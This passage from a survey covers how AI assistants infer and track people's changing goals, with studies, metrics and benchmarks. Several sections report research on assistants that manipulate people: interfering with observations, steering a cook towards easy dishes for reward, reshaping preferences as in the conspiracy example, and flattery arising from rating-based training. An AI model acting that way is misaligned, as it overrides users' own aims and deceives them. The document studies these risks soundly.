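Knowing the true subtask improved the policy trained on beliefs by little more than one step. This policy also beat the other one when both knew the true subtask, so much of its advantage must come from better planning. In this maze, an assistant can do well by visiting places the person is unlikely to reach soon, even if it doesn't know where they are going next. The task is therefore a weak test of how much goal inference helps.

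### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

Some policies have no input or output that represents the person's goal. Researchers often train them in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup, and test them with partners they didn't train with.

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) trains a policy with two levels. The upper level observes the game and picks one of five or six skills. The lower level chooses actions according to that skill until the policy ends it. To keep the skills distinct, the lower level receives a bonus when its action probabilities under one skill differ from the average across all skills. The policy trained with 16 simulated partners of varying style and ability.

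Twenty-four people then played with this assistant and with one trained by HiPT, an earlier hierarchical method. A delivered soup earns 20 points.

| Kitchen layout | HiPT | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

The new method did better in every layout, though the paper doesn't report how much these scores varied between people. Ahmad and colleagues describe the skills as responses to different patterns of human behaviour, and recordings of a few sessions support this. The bonus only rewards skills for differing from one another, so any link between a skill and the partner's behaviour has to come from the reward for delivering soup. The assistant can switch skills during an episode, but each simulated partner kept the same policy throughout,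 and the goal was always to deliver soup.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) examines a simpler policy for signs of inference. The assistant had a memory but no component for modelling its partner. Its simulated partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and the assistant could tell them which task to do. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speeds from the assistant's internal state. The probes did no better than a baseline at the start of an episode, but became increasingly accurate as it went on.

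When the assistant couldn't choose its partner's job, its memory held much less of this information about the partner. Training apparently produces a model of the partner mainly when that model can improve the assistant's decisions. For example, a kitchen assistant that can only wash up may never learn to tell whether its partner is making soup or salad.

In half of this experiment's training episodes, a different partner took over partway through. In later tests, the first partner was fast at one job and the replacement was fast at the other. The assistant changed which job it assigned, and the rate of soup deliveries recovered. This is evidence that a policy can learn to discard an outdated estimate of a partner's abilities, but the goal stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether a policy can do this for goals.

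### The dispute over explicit goals

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) discusses household robots that receive no instructions. Patel and Chernova see problems both with inferring goals explicitly and with skipping that step.

They make three objections to robots that infer the current goal and then plan for it. The designer has to supply every possible goal and label past actions with the right one, which takes a lot of work. The robot helps only once its belief is concentrated on one goal, which may leave little time to act when there are many possible goals. It also ignores habits, so it can't predict from the time of day that the person will want coffee at eight o'clock, or that they will want cream and sugar with it.

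An alternative is to learn what the person usually does next and do it for them. This needs no goal labels and can predict actions hours ahead, but it ignores the purpose of those actions. If a cook usually fetches a carton of stock at six, the robot will fetch one at six, even if the cook is already boiling bones to make stock. A robot that infers the carton is for soup could recognise that it is no longer needed.

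The objection about labels is the strongest of the three. The objection about timing applies to assistants that wait for a single goal to pass a threshold, but the feeding robot that considered every possible bite started helping immediately. The prior can also include habits, for example by giving coffee a higher probability at eight o'clock.

Patel and Chernova's own system, GAP, still infers goals. A language model generates a set of goals from a log of the person's days and labels the past actions with them. GAP then learns the usual steps for each goal and runs a particle filter that can track several goals at once and drop those with no recent activity. A separate network predicts which goals will come next, partly from the time of day. GAP can therefore track goals that change during the day.

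In tests with a simulated resident who reacted to the robot, GAP saved a net 17.7% of the resident's actions, compared with 2.1% for the better of two methods that predict actions directly. About a quarter of GAP's actions prepared for goals that the resident hadn't started, and these were correct less often than its help with current goals (53% vs. 62%). The main comparison didn't include a method that only infers the current goal, so the results support the criticism of action prediction but don't test the criticism of goal inference.

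### Choosing how much to leave to training

| | Separate recogniser | Trained policy with goal predictions or a belief | Trained policy with neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Read the belief and the likelihoods behind it | Read the belief or predictions, though they may not explain the action | Train probes on labelled examples |
| Data | Candidate goals, priors, and action costs or methods | A simulator, sample goals and a model of the person | A simulator and many varied partners |
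| New partner | Adjust the prior or β | Works if the simulated people were similar enough | Works if the training partners were varied enough |
| Wrong model of the person | Correct the likelihood | Correct the model and usually retrain | Change the partners and retrain |

An assistant may display a readable prediction of a person's goal without using it to choose actions. AssistanceZero can display the house it predicts, but it works equally well when its choice of action ignores that prediction. Lin and colleagues' policy is easier to check because it takes the belief as an input, so a designer can change the probabilities by hand and see whether the action changes.

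All of these approaches need a good model of people. A separate recogniser encodes the model in its likelihoods, and a trained policy learns it from the simulated people used in training. An error in the model can affect the assistant's behaviour as well as its accuracy. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that if the person follows the Boltzmann model, the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with observations.

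A separate recogniser is also easier to adapt to changing goals. To track a cook who switches from soup to salad, a designer can lower one number, the filter's persistence probability κ. With AssistanceZero, they would have to add goal-switching builders to the simulation and retrain the network. The Overcooked assistant that adapted to a new partner was trained with such switches. Training only on fixed goals doesn't teach a policy to discount old evidence when the goal changes.

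## Testing whether goals are recognised correctly

An assistant needs testing before it works beside people, whether a designer wrote its likelihoods or it learned to infer goals during training. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a system can be right most of the time and still be confidently wrong just after the person changes their mind. A tester can proceed as follows:

1. Record whole sessions, including some in which the person changes goal, gives up, or does something that isn't on the list of candidates.
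2. Label the person's goal at every action before looking at the system's guesses.
3. Replay each session one action at a time, so that the system can't use later actions, and save its probability for every goal.
4. Score the guesses with several measures, separately before and after each change of goal.
5. Repeat the test under conditions that the designer didn't assume.
6. Have people use the assistant live, since a recording can't show how they would have responded to its help.

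Some language-model assistants don't give probabilities. The tester can ask such a model for them after each action, or score only its leading guess.

### One cook, two recognisers

Suppose a cook starts making soup, finds after five actions that there is no stock, and makes salad instead. The table shows the probability that each of two recognisers, Slow and Jumpy, assigns to the true goal after each action. "Wrong" means another dish has a higher probability.

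| Action | True goal | Slow | Jumpy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Wash carrots | Soup | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2. Chop carrots | Soup | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3. Take a bowl for the peelings | Soup | 0.70 | 0.40 (wrong) |
| 4. Fetch olive oil | Soup | 0.80 | 0.35 (wrong) |
| 5. Fill a pot | Soup | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 6. Take out lettuce | Salad | 0.02 (wrong) | 0.40 (wrong) |
| 7. Tear lettuce | Salad | 0.05 (wrong) | 0.75 |
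| 8. Tip carrots into the bowl | Salad | 0.30 (wrong) | 0.85 |
| 9. Make dressing | Salad | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10. Toss | Salad | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Both are right seven times out of ten, but they differ on every other measure:

| Measure | Slow | Jumpy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy over the session | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy before the switch | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy after the switch | 40% | 80% |
| First correct guess after the switch | 4th action | 2nd action |
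| Last wrong guess | Action 8 | Action 6 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 |
| Log loss | 0.99 | 0.51 |

A false alarm here means the leading guess moves away from the true goal while the person is still pursuing it. Log loss, which Jain and Argall also used, is high for confident mistakes. Slow was almost certain of the wrong dish at actions 6 and 7, so those two actions account for 70% of its log loss. Overall, Slow's log loss is barely better than the 1.10 that a recogniser would get by always giving the three dishes equal probability.

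Which recogniser is more useful depends on how the assistant uses the estimate. If the assistant works on a dish whenever the recogniser's confidence in it is above 90%, Slow would make it wrongly heat the pot while the cook is tearing lettuce. Jumpy would avoid that mistake because it never gives a wrong dish more than 65%. But if the assistant rearranges the worktop every time the leading guess changes, Jumpy would make it do so three times and Slow only once.

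With many sessions, a tester can also plot accuracy against the fraction of the task seen. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) uses this measure on recordings of real people cooking one of five recipes:

accuracy at fraction λ = (the number of sessions where the guess is right after a fraction λ of the actions) ÷ (the number of sessions)

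Fractions make sense here because the recordings differ in length, averaging 58 actions for sandwiches and 111 for brownies. The study counts a tie for first place as wrong, since an assistant would have to choose between the tied goals at random. If ties counted as right, a recogniser that always rated every dish equally would score 100%. The study also shows why the test should use realistic time limits. Ramírez and Geffner's method became less accurate after the first 20% of the actions, mainly because the planner couldn't solve such large problems well, or at all, in the 340 seconds allowed.

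This kind of curve can hide slow recovery if people change goals at different points in the task, so the tester should also align the sessions at the moment of the change. Standard measures don't cover recovery after a change of goal. For example, *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) reports accuracy, precision, running time and the average number of goals the recogniser names, but nothing about changes of goal.

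The convergence point, the usual measure of how early a recogniser settles on the right goal, can rank a worse recogniser above a better one, as Min, Baikadi and colleagues (2016) show in *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition*. They compare two recognisers on two sessions of three actions each. Both are right throughout the first session. In the second, one is wrong throughout and the other is right from the second action onwards. Lower scores are better, but the measure ignores sessions that end on a wrong guess, so the worse recogniser scores 0.33 and the better one 0.50. Min and colleagues add a penalty for such sessions, which changes the scores to 0.83 and 0.50.

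### Measuring recovery in conversation

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measured how language-model assistants in customer service cope when the customer's goal changes. The benchmark has 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. The paper reports 2,835 task sequences, which appears to count three runs of each task with each of three models. A simulated customer with one of five personalities works through a list of goals in order, such as proving their identity, asking about recent transactions and disputing one.

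The benchmark has four measures:

- Task success is a weighted average of whether the assistant took the right actions (45%), behaved as required (30%) and passed on the right information (25%).
- Tool use efficiency combines the share of tool calls that ran successfully (60%) with the share that had valid inputs (40%).
- Redundancy is the share of tool calls that repeat an identical call within three turns, or go beyond two calls to the same function in a batch.
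- Recovery time is the number of turns from the change of goal until the assistant acknowledges the new goal, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the times are 2, 3 and 5.

The newly written retail tasks show how much a success rate can hide:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-3.7-Sonnet |
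| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 50.7% | 51.3% | 61.6% |
| Tool use efficiency | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Redundant tool calls | 89.1% | 66.5% | 75.9% |
| Goal changes recovered from | 88.0% | 53.5% | 91.8% |
| Goal changes passed to a human | 12.0% | 45.1% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o and Gemini succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o recovered from far more changes of goal. It also wasted more tool calls. The efficiency score did not reflect this waste because a repeated call still runs successfully and has valid inputs, so an assistant could make the same call three times and get full marks.

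A goal change counts as "recovered" here if the assistant acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it doesn't achieve the goal. Nearly all the unrecovered changes in the table were transfers, so Gemini's low recovery rate mostly reflects how often it transferred customers, which doesn't necessarily mean that it misunderstood what they wanted. The rates are also based on only 50 goal changes for GPT-4o and 71 for Gemini.

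The paper's most striking comparison is unreliable. The abstract gives recovery rates on airline tasks of 92.2% for GPT-4o and 48.6% for Gemini, but according to the appendix, the researchers ran out of credits before they could assess Gemini's recovery on those tasks. All three models tested are also old now. The paper's measures are more useful than its scores, though the simulated customers usually announce each change of goal.

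### Where the true goal comes from

Every measure so far compares the system's guess with a label for the person's goal. A tester can get these labels by assigning people goals, asking them what they were doing, or having observers judge their goals. Each method is less reliable when people work out what they want as they go.

In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether an assistant in smart glasses could infer a request before the wearer made it. They assigned the goals through 165 scripts, which 348 people acted out in 3,477 recordings. In one script, the person puts something in a recycling bin and then faces a different kind of item, and the goal is to look up whether that item can be recycled. The model receives about 30 seconds of video, a transcript of the audio, artificial data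 from apps such as a calendar, and descriptions of the person's earlier recordings. It either chooses from four goals or writes its own, which another language model scores as relevant (1), borderline (0.5) or irrelevant (0).

GPT-4.1, the best model in the full test, chose the right goal 88% of the time but averaged only 0.55 when it had to write one. Borderline answers score 0.5, so this average doesn't mean that 55% of its written goals were relevant. On a smaller set of clips with similar options, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. This set contained only clips on which annotators had agreed closely, so people might do worse on ordinary ones. Human raters comparing the written goals agreed with each other only 75.2% of the time, and the automatic judge agreed with them 76.8% of the time.

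Scripts give each clip a clear label, but the person never has to choose a goal, and nobody in these clips changes their mind. The researchers also cut the off-script parts, which reduced 155 hours of usable video to 29. Since every remaining clip contains a goal, the benchmark can't test whether an assistant stays silent when it should.

Self-reports can capture goals that people chose themselves, as in the phone study where volunteers described what they had been doing when they switched apps. But someone who started making a salad without planning to may later remember having planned it, and asking them during the task may push them to decide sooner. Observers who label a recording don't interrupt the person, but they can label only what it shows. If the person's actions so far fit two goals, observers may agree on the wrong one.

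Some researchers label past actions with the goal that the person eventually achieved. Min and colleagues did this with 137 pupils playing a game about an outbreak of illness on an island. The pupils took 77,182 actions and achieved 893 goals, or about 86 actions per goal. They often explored before they found out what there was to do, so some actions are labelled with a goal that the pupil hadn't yet thought of. This labelling lowers the score of a recogniser that correctly detects no goal in those actions.

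A system's measured accuracy depends on when the person is judged to have switched goals. Suppose the cook in the trace took out the lettuce as a garnish and gave up on soup only after tearing it. The switch then comes two actions later, so Slow's accuracy rises to 90% while Jumpy's stays at 70%. Testers should therefore let labellers mark a stretch of actions as "undecided", and check whether the systems' ranking changes if the switch is moved by an action or two.

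### Simulated people flatter the recogniser

Most experiments in this field use simulated people, often built on the same assumptions as the recogniser. Suppose soup and salad are equally likely, the recogniser assumes β = 1, and the cook takes the pot. In the earlier example, the probability of taking the pot was 0.79 for soup and 0.11 for salad, so the recogniser gives soup a probability of 88%. If the simulated cooks also choose with β = 1, soup is the right answer in 88% of such cases, and the recogniser looks perfectly calibrated. If real cooks behave as if β = 0.2, the probabilities of taking the pot are 0.43 and 0.29, and soup is right only 60% of the time.

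Researchers who reconstruct objects from scattered waves use the term "inverse crime" for using the same theoretical model both to generate test data and to interpret it (Wirgin, 2004, *The inverse crime*). Such a test can still catch bugs in a goal recogniser, because a recogniser that fails on data that fits its own assumptions is unlikely to do better on data that doesn't.

When agents don't plan the way SIPS assumes, the effect on its accuracy is hard to predict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first tested it on agents that did plan that way. In Block Words, three quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the true goal first 87% of the time. This fell to 73% with real people and to 43% with agents that judged their distance to the goal more crudely. In the maze, SIPS scored 73% with matching agents, slightly higher with real people (79%), and higher still (90%) with agents that judged distances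 more accurately than it assumed.

Language models that play the user have a different bias. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators did the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators rarely expressed annoyance and tended to give all the details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and in a small trial, telling a simulator to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall.

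The automatic scoring, which checked whether the final database matched the expected one, also often disagreed with people's own judgements. People judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of these people may have been mistaken, and later audits found faults in the benchmark. The participants were also role-playing goals that the researchers had given them, so the comparison can't show how people behave when they discover a goal along the way.

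Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users both underestimated and overestimated an assistant's success with people in the United States. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation. It also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulation predicted its results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

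As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues recommend that testers compare systems broadly in simulation, then have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the systems' ranking stays the same.

### Five checks beyond the standard test

The conditions that a designer didn't assume are often the ordinary ones in a kitchen. These checks cover the most important:

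| Check | What to do | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong β | Simulate cooks with a quarter and four times the assumed β | Confidence that exceeds accuracy |
| Errors | Add slips, short-sighted plans and brief confusion between goals | False alarms, and slow recovery from them |
| Unlisted goals | Have the cook bake bread | How often a listed dish passes the threshold for acting |
| Several switches | Go from soup to salad and back, or alternate | Recovery after each switch, not only the first |
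| New users | Test on people who contributed no data to the system | The worst results for any person or group, not only the average |

Testers should introduce one kind of error at a time. If they introduce every kind together, they can see that accuracy fell but not what to fix. Alanqary and colleagues did something similar when they removed goal mistakes, limited planning and action slips from their model separately to find out which parts explained people's judgements.

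Repeated switches should be tested separately, because an assistant that handles one change of goal may not handle the next. Ghose and colleagues' simulations don't cover this, since each cook switched at most once. If a cook goes back to making soup after switching away from it, the test can show whether the assistant kept the useful evidence from before. A cook who alternates between two goals can be used to test whether the assistant can allow for both at once.

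### Testing over months

A one-hour test can't show whether an assistant adapts when a cook who made soup all winter switches to salad in spring. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, discuss how to study people's use of chatbots over longer periods. They focus mainly on risks such as emotional dependence, but also point out that people's higher-level goals can change over months, while most evaluations assume preferences are fixed.

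Three kinds of study can test whether an assistant recognises people's goals correctly. Controlled trials can show what caused a change, but people drop out and may behave differently when they know that researchers are recording them. Field studies capture ordinary behaviour, but other events can explain the results, and companies hold most of the data. Simulations are cheap, but they become unrealistic over long periods. A tester could combine a controlled trial with a field study by following the same households, asking them to label their goals in a few sessions each month, and randomly giving some of them an assistant that stops learning after the first month. If the assistant that keeps learning is no better at recognising goals by the sixth month than the one that stopped, it isn't tracking the households' changing habits.

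Mitchell and colleagues also warn against measuring time by the amount of text. Ten questions about salad in one evening may all concern the same dinner, but one question a week for ten weeks suggests a new habit. The test data should therefore include dates, with realistic gaps between sessions.

An assistant can seem to improve when people stop using it. Suppose it guesses goals correctly 90% of the time for ten cooks and 60% of the time for another ten, an average of 75%. If five cooks from the second group stop using it, the average rises to 80% without any cook getting better help. The tester should compare the same people's results from month to month and find out why the others left.

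## When the assistant influences the person's goals

An assistant's measured accuracy can also rise because the assistant changes what people do. Suppose a cook hasn't decided what to have for dinner. Left alone on such evenings, they would make soup 50% of the time, salad 30% and a smoothie 20%. The assistant guesses that they want a smoothie and assembles the blender. A smoothie now takes the least effort, so the cook settles for one on half of the evenings when they would have made something else. The guess is then right 60% of the time (20% plus half of the remaining 80%) instead of 20%.

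The assistant logs all of those smoothies as correct predictions. If the designer then uses the log to set the priors, the one for a smoothie triples, and the assistant reaches for the blender even more readily.

Better inference doesn't break this loop. Once the cook is peeling a banana, they really do want a smoothie, and a perfect recogniser would infer that correctly, but the inference wouldn't show whether the assistant should have led them to want one.

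A designer can at least model the influence by making the filter's transition probabilities, P(g | g′), also depend on the assistant's last action. The filter would then give a switch to a smoothie a higher probability after the assistant had set out the blender. But if the assistant is rewarded for dishes finished quickly, a planner using the same model can find that steering the cook towards the easiest dish yields more reward than helping with the one the cook had in mind.

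To measure the influence, a tester can randomly choose some evenings when the assistant guesses the cook's goal but doesn't act on the guess. If the guess "smoothie" is right on 20% of those evenings and 60% of the others, the help accounts for the difference. This test misses habits that outlast the help, because a cook who has had smoothies for a month may make one even when the assistant doesn't help. To detect those habits, the tester must compare the household with others that never had the assistant.

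How much the influence matters depends on the level of the goal. A cook who only wanted a quick dinner loses nothing by having a smoothie, but one who had meant to learn to make stock this winter loses something they cared about if they have smoothies every night instead.

### Which version of the person should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant understands both requests but still has to choose which one to follow.

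They describe such situations with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of actions for the assistant, a
- a set of possible states of mind for the person, θ, covering anything that affects how they judge outcomes
- the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)
- a reward for each state of mind, R_θ(s, a, s′).

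In an assistance game, the person's goals, θ, stay fixed. Here the assistant's action can change them, and the person may judge the same action differently depending on which goals they have. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He would hate this change now and love it afterwards. In a kitchen version of the same problem, the cook starts out wanting to make soup. Each evening, the assistant either gets out the blender, which leaves the cook preferring smoothies the next evening, or does nothing, which leaves them preferring soup. A cook who prefers soup values the blender at −4, and a cook who prefers smoothies values it at +4. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both.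 The table shows the value of getting out the blender three evenings in a row.

| Whose judgement counts | Value | What this choice permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cook at the start | −4 − 4 − 4 = −12 | Holding people to an old preference after they have changed their minds |
| The cook on each evening | −4 + 4 + 4 = +4 | Changing people, if there is enough time for it to pay off |
| The cook at the end | +4 + 4 + 4 = +12 | Any influence that people end up approving of |
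| The cook on reflection | −12 or +12 | Whatever the designer thinks reflection would favour |
| Every version of the cook | Rejected by the cook who prefers soup | Only help that no version would object to |

Counting the earlier goal can also lead to influence, although it looks safest here. If the cook had started out preferring smoothies and later drifted back to soup, the assistant would get out the blender to change their preference back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The assistant encourages him to become one, but he finds that he dislikes the life. The assistant keeps him working as a poet anyway, because only his original ambition counts.

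The later goal gives the assistant the most freedom. If only the person's final judgement counts, getting out the blender is worthwhile even for a single evening. If each evening's judgement counts, it breaks even over two evenings and comes out ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for an assistant that can permanently change a person and that adds up rewards as the person experiences them. If it plans far enough ahead, it will make the change whenever the person's average reward can be higher afterwards than without the change.

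Planning over a short period rules out slow persuasion, but it also fails to account for delayed harm. A video site that optimises only for the next click will recommend clickbait, which lowers people's trust in later recommendations.

The person's judgement on reflection is an attractive standard, but somebody has to work out what that judgement would be, and it can't be derived from the numbers. Suppose the assistant sets out vegetables for someone who dislikes them, and the person comes to enjoy them. The numbers could be exactly the same as in the blender example, yet many people would approve of this influence.

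The designer can avoid that decision by requiring that every version of the person be at least as well off as if the assistant had done nothing. In the blender example, though, only doing nothing meets this requirement. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and concluded that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also assumed that the designer already knows every possible state of mind and how the assistant's actions would change it, so uncertainty about people can only make the choice harder.

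They argue that some current training methods make this choice implicitly. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles the objective that counts the person's judgement at each moment. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies resembles the one that counts the final judgement, which may help explain why chatbots flatter. These comparisons simplify how the systems work. The paper's examples are small constructed cases, which show that each objective can fail but not how often real assistants change what people want.

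### Contributions that people don't notice

Chat logs give some evidence of where the details of a goal come from. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 real conversations from four chatbot platforms, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They treated a goal as a desired outcome, such as a salad for six, plus its requirements, such as "no nuts". Their program, CoTrace, uses language models to split each message into small actions, trace each requirement back to the message that introduced it, and judge which earlier actions influenced the requirement.

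People did 75% to 89% of the goal shaping, depending on the type of task, but the models' share grew as goals became more specific. The models contributed about a third of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In the kitchen, for example, the cook would choose to make a salad, and the assistant would decide that it has a mustard dressing and takes twenty minutes.

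The models also influenced requirements that people stated themselves. In a sample of 30 such requirements, 60% came after a draft or other work from the model prompted the person to ask for a change. For example, a cook who sees walnuts in the assistant's recipe may say "no nuts", which they might never have thought to mention otherwise.

How people and assistants communicate affects these shares. In simulated sessions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the user gave only vague directions. Requiring the assistant to send a message before each tool call raised its share from 25% to 43%, probably because it proposed plans instead of only reporting finished work. An assistant that explains itself more may therefore shape the goal more.

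The simulations contain a version of the blender loop. The final work met 75% of the requirements the assistant introduced, compared with 63% of the user's. But the assistant had fulfilled about a third of its own requirements in the same turn that it introduced them. Excluding those, the final work met 61.5% of the assistant's requirements. An evaluation that counts satisfied requirements will overstate the performance of an assistant that introduces requirements it is already meeting.

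Kim and colleagues studied what people notice by having ten people plan a trip with a language model and then look through CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. Nine said the analysis revealed things they had missed. One agreed with the results but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

The ratings give weaker support to the idea that people overlook the model's influence on their goals. On a five-point scale, people lowered their rating of how much of the work they had carried out themselves by 1.8 points. Their ratings of the model's part in shaping the goals changed by 1.6 points on average, but some went up and others down, and the mean fell by 0.4. People had misjudged the model's role but had not consistently underestimated it. Some may have simply moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. CoTrace can identify who introduced a requirement, but not whether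 the person would have wanted it anyway.

### Goals that an AI system writes

A person can also accept a suggested goal and then not pursue it. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 US adults to write a reflection on their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals based on it. The other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had written from their reflection.

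The model's goals were more specific, measurable and time-bound. An automatic judge gave them 4.69 out of 5 for such qualities, against 3.70 for people's own goals, and human raters found a similar gap. People's attitudes went the other way:

| | Own goals | AI-written goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
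| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row shows self-reported actions from the 332 people who answered the follow-up survey. People who had written their own goals also remembered them better.

Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to lost ownership. They estimate that people's initial sense of ownership accounted for about a third of the effect on later action, though the margin of error was wide. The loss of commitment they trace to ownership was about 55% larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for such help.

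Another explanation is that the model chose the wrong goals. People writing their own goals can choose what they most want, while the model had to guess from a short text. The lower scores for "reflects what I truly want" fit that explanation too. An experiment could separate the effect of authorship from the effect of a poor guess by giving people a well-written version of goals they had already chosen. Nobody in this study could edit the model's goals, so the results apply to leaving all of the goal writing to the model. The researchers recommend that the person write the first draft and the tool then suggest improvements.

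An assistant that tracks goals should treat a person's acceptance of a suggested goal as weak evidence that they hold it. If the assistant proposes "cook from scratch four nights a week" and the cook taps "OK", the cook may never have adopted the goal, so the assistant shouldn't interpret a takeaway on Tuesday as a change of goal.

### Building long-term goals together

Tempo, the system in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), involves the person more. It takes screenshots of their everyday computer use and organises them into four levels: operations (such as a search), actions with a purpose, recurring activities, and "strivings" (long-term personal goals). The person answers twelve questions about their life before it starts. Afterwards, they can reword, remove or merge strivings, or move an activity from one striving to another.

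Later inferences cannot override these edits. If the cook changes "trying to save money on food" to "trying to feed my family well", Tempo keeps the new wording until the cook changes it again, even if later screenshots point to a different goal.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. They rated 80% of the strivings it inferred as at least somewhat accurate, but a version without the hierarchy or the twelve answers did just as well (79%). The answers helped Tempo reflect people's priorities, and the hierarchy helped it produce a more representative set of goals. The hierarchy also made the inferences easier to check. When participants could trace a striving down through activities and actions, 93% found the reasoning sufficiently transparent, compared with 43% when they saw only the strivings and raw screenshots.

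Even so, several people accepted strivings without looking at the evidence because the strivings felt validating. One person said that when Tempo ran without their answers, it used descriptions "that I should consider using in the future". Being watched also changed what people did, so Tempo was inferring goals partly from behaviour it had caused. One person worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp.

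Binding edits stop the system from overruling the person, but they also preserve a flattering goal the person approved too quickly or one they have since given up. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems prompt people to revisit old strivings. A one-week study with a single editing session couldn't test whether the edits improve later inferences.

Some participants could tell that a striving was wrong but couldn't say what should replace it, and wanted Tempo to offer alternatives. Alternatives would make editing easier but give some of the authorship back to the system. Offering several options and asking the person to put their choice in their own words might preserve more of their sense of ownership, though neither study tested this.

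### Keeping inferred goals apart from endorsed ones

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared record for office work, called a goal graph, that would make the source of each goal visible. Each goal has entries for its outcome, who is responsible, who else it involves, when and where the work happens, why it matters and how to achieve it. The "why" entry can link a goal to several broader ones, and the "how" entry links it to smaller ones.

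The graph marks goals that the person has stated or endorsed differently from those that the system has only inferred. It also keeps a history of changes and notes whether each goal is active, complete or abandoned. Part of a kitchen version might look like this:

| Goal | Status | Source | History |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eat by seven | Endorsed | The cook said so | No changes |
| Make a smoothie | Inferred | The cook took a banana after the assistant set out the blender | Replaced soup at 6.10 |
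| Eat more fruit | Inferred | Four smoothies this month | The cook has not confirmed it |

Molinaro and colleagues want the source entry to separate the person's own statements from the system's proposals. To deal with the loop, the source entry should also include what the assistant did just before a goal changed, as in the smoothie entry. The designer could then exclude that smoothie when updating the prior, so the assistant would have less reason to infer that the cook wants to eat more fruit.

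Asking the person to confirm every entry would keep the record accurate, but Molinaro and colleagues warn that it could become a burden. With 40 goals and one check a week for each, the person would face nearly six questions a day. Tired people may also approve whatever appears, so the assistant's inferences would become endorsed goals without much thought. Too much precision can also hinder some work. A researcher exploring a new topic, or a cook seeing what is in the fridge, may do better with a vague goal.

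Molinaro and colleagues suggest combining existing entries, automatic updates and occasional questions, and asking mainly when different readings of a goal would lead to very different actions. Until the person confirms an inferred goal, the assistant could use it only for help that is easy to undo, and delete it after a few weeks if the person hasn't confirmed it.

A record like this also creates a risk, because a manager could use it to monitor employees or to decide what they should pursue. Molinaro et al. therefore want limits on which colleagues, managers, organisations and AI systems can see each goal. They also argue that an inferred goal shouldn't automatically have the same standing as one the person has endorsed. Otherwise, an employee who reads job advertisements for a friend could have "looking for another job" recorded as their own goal.

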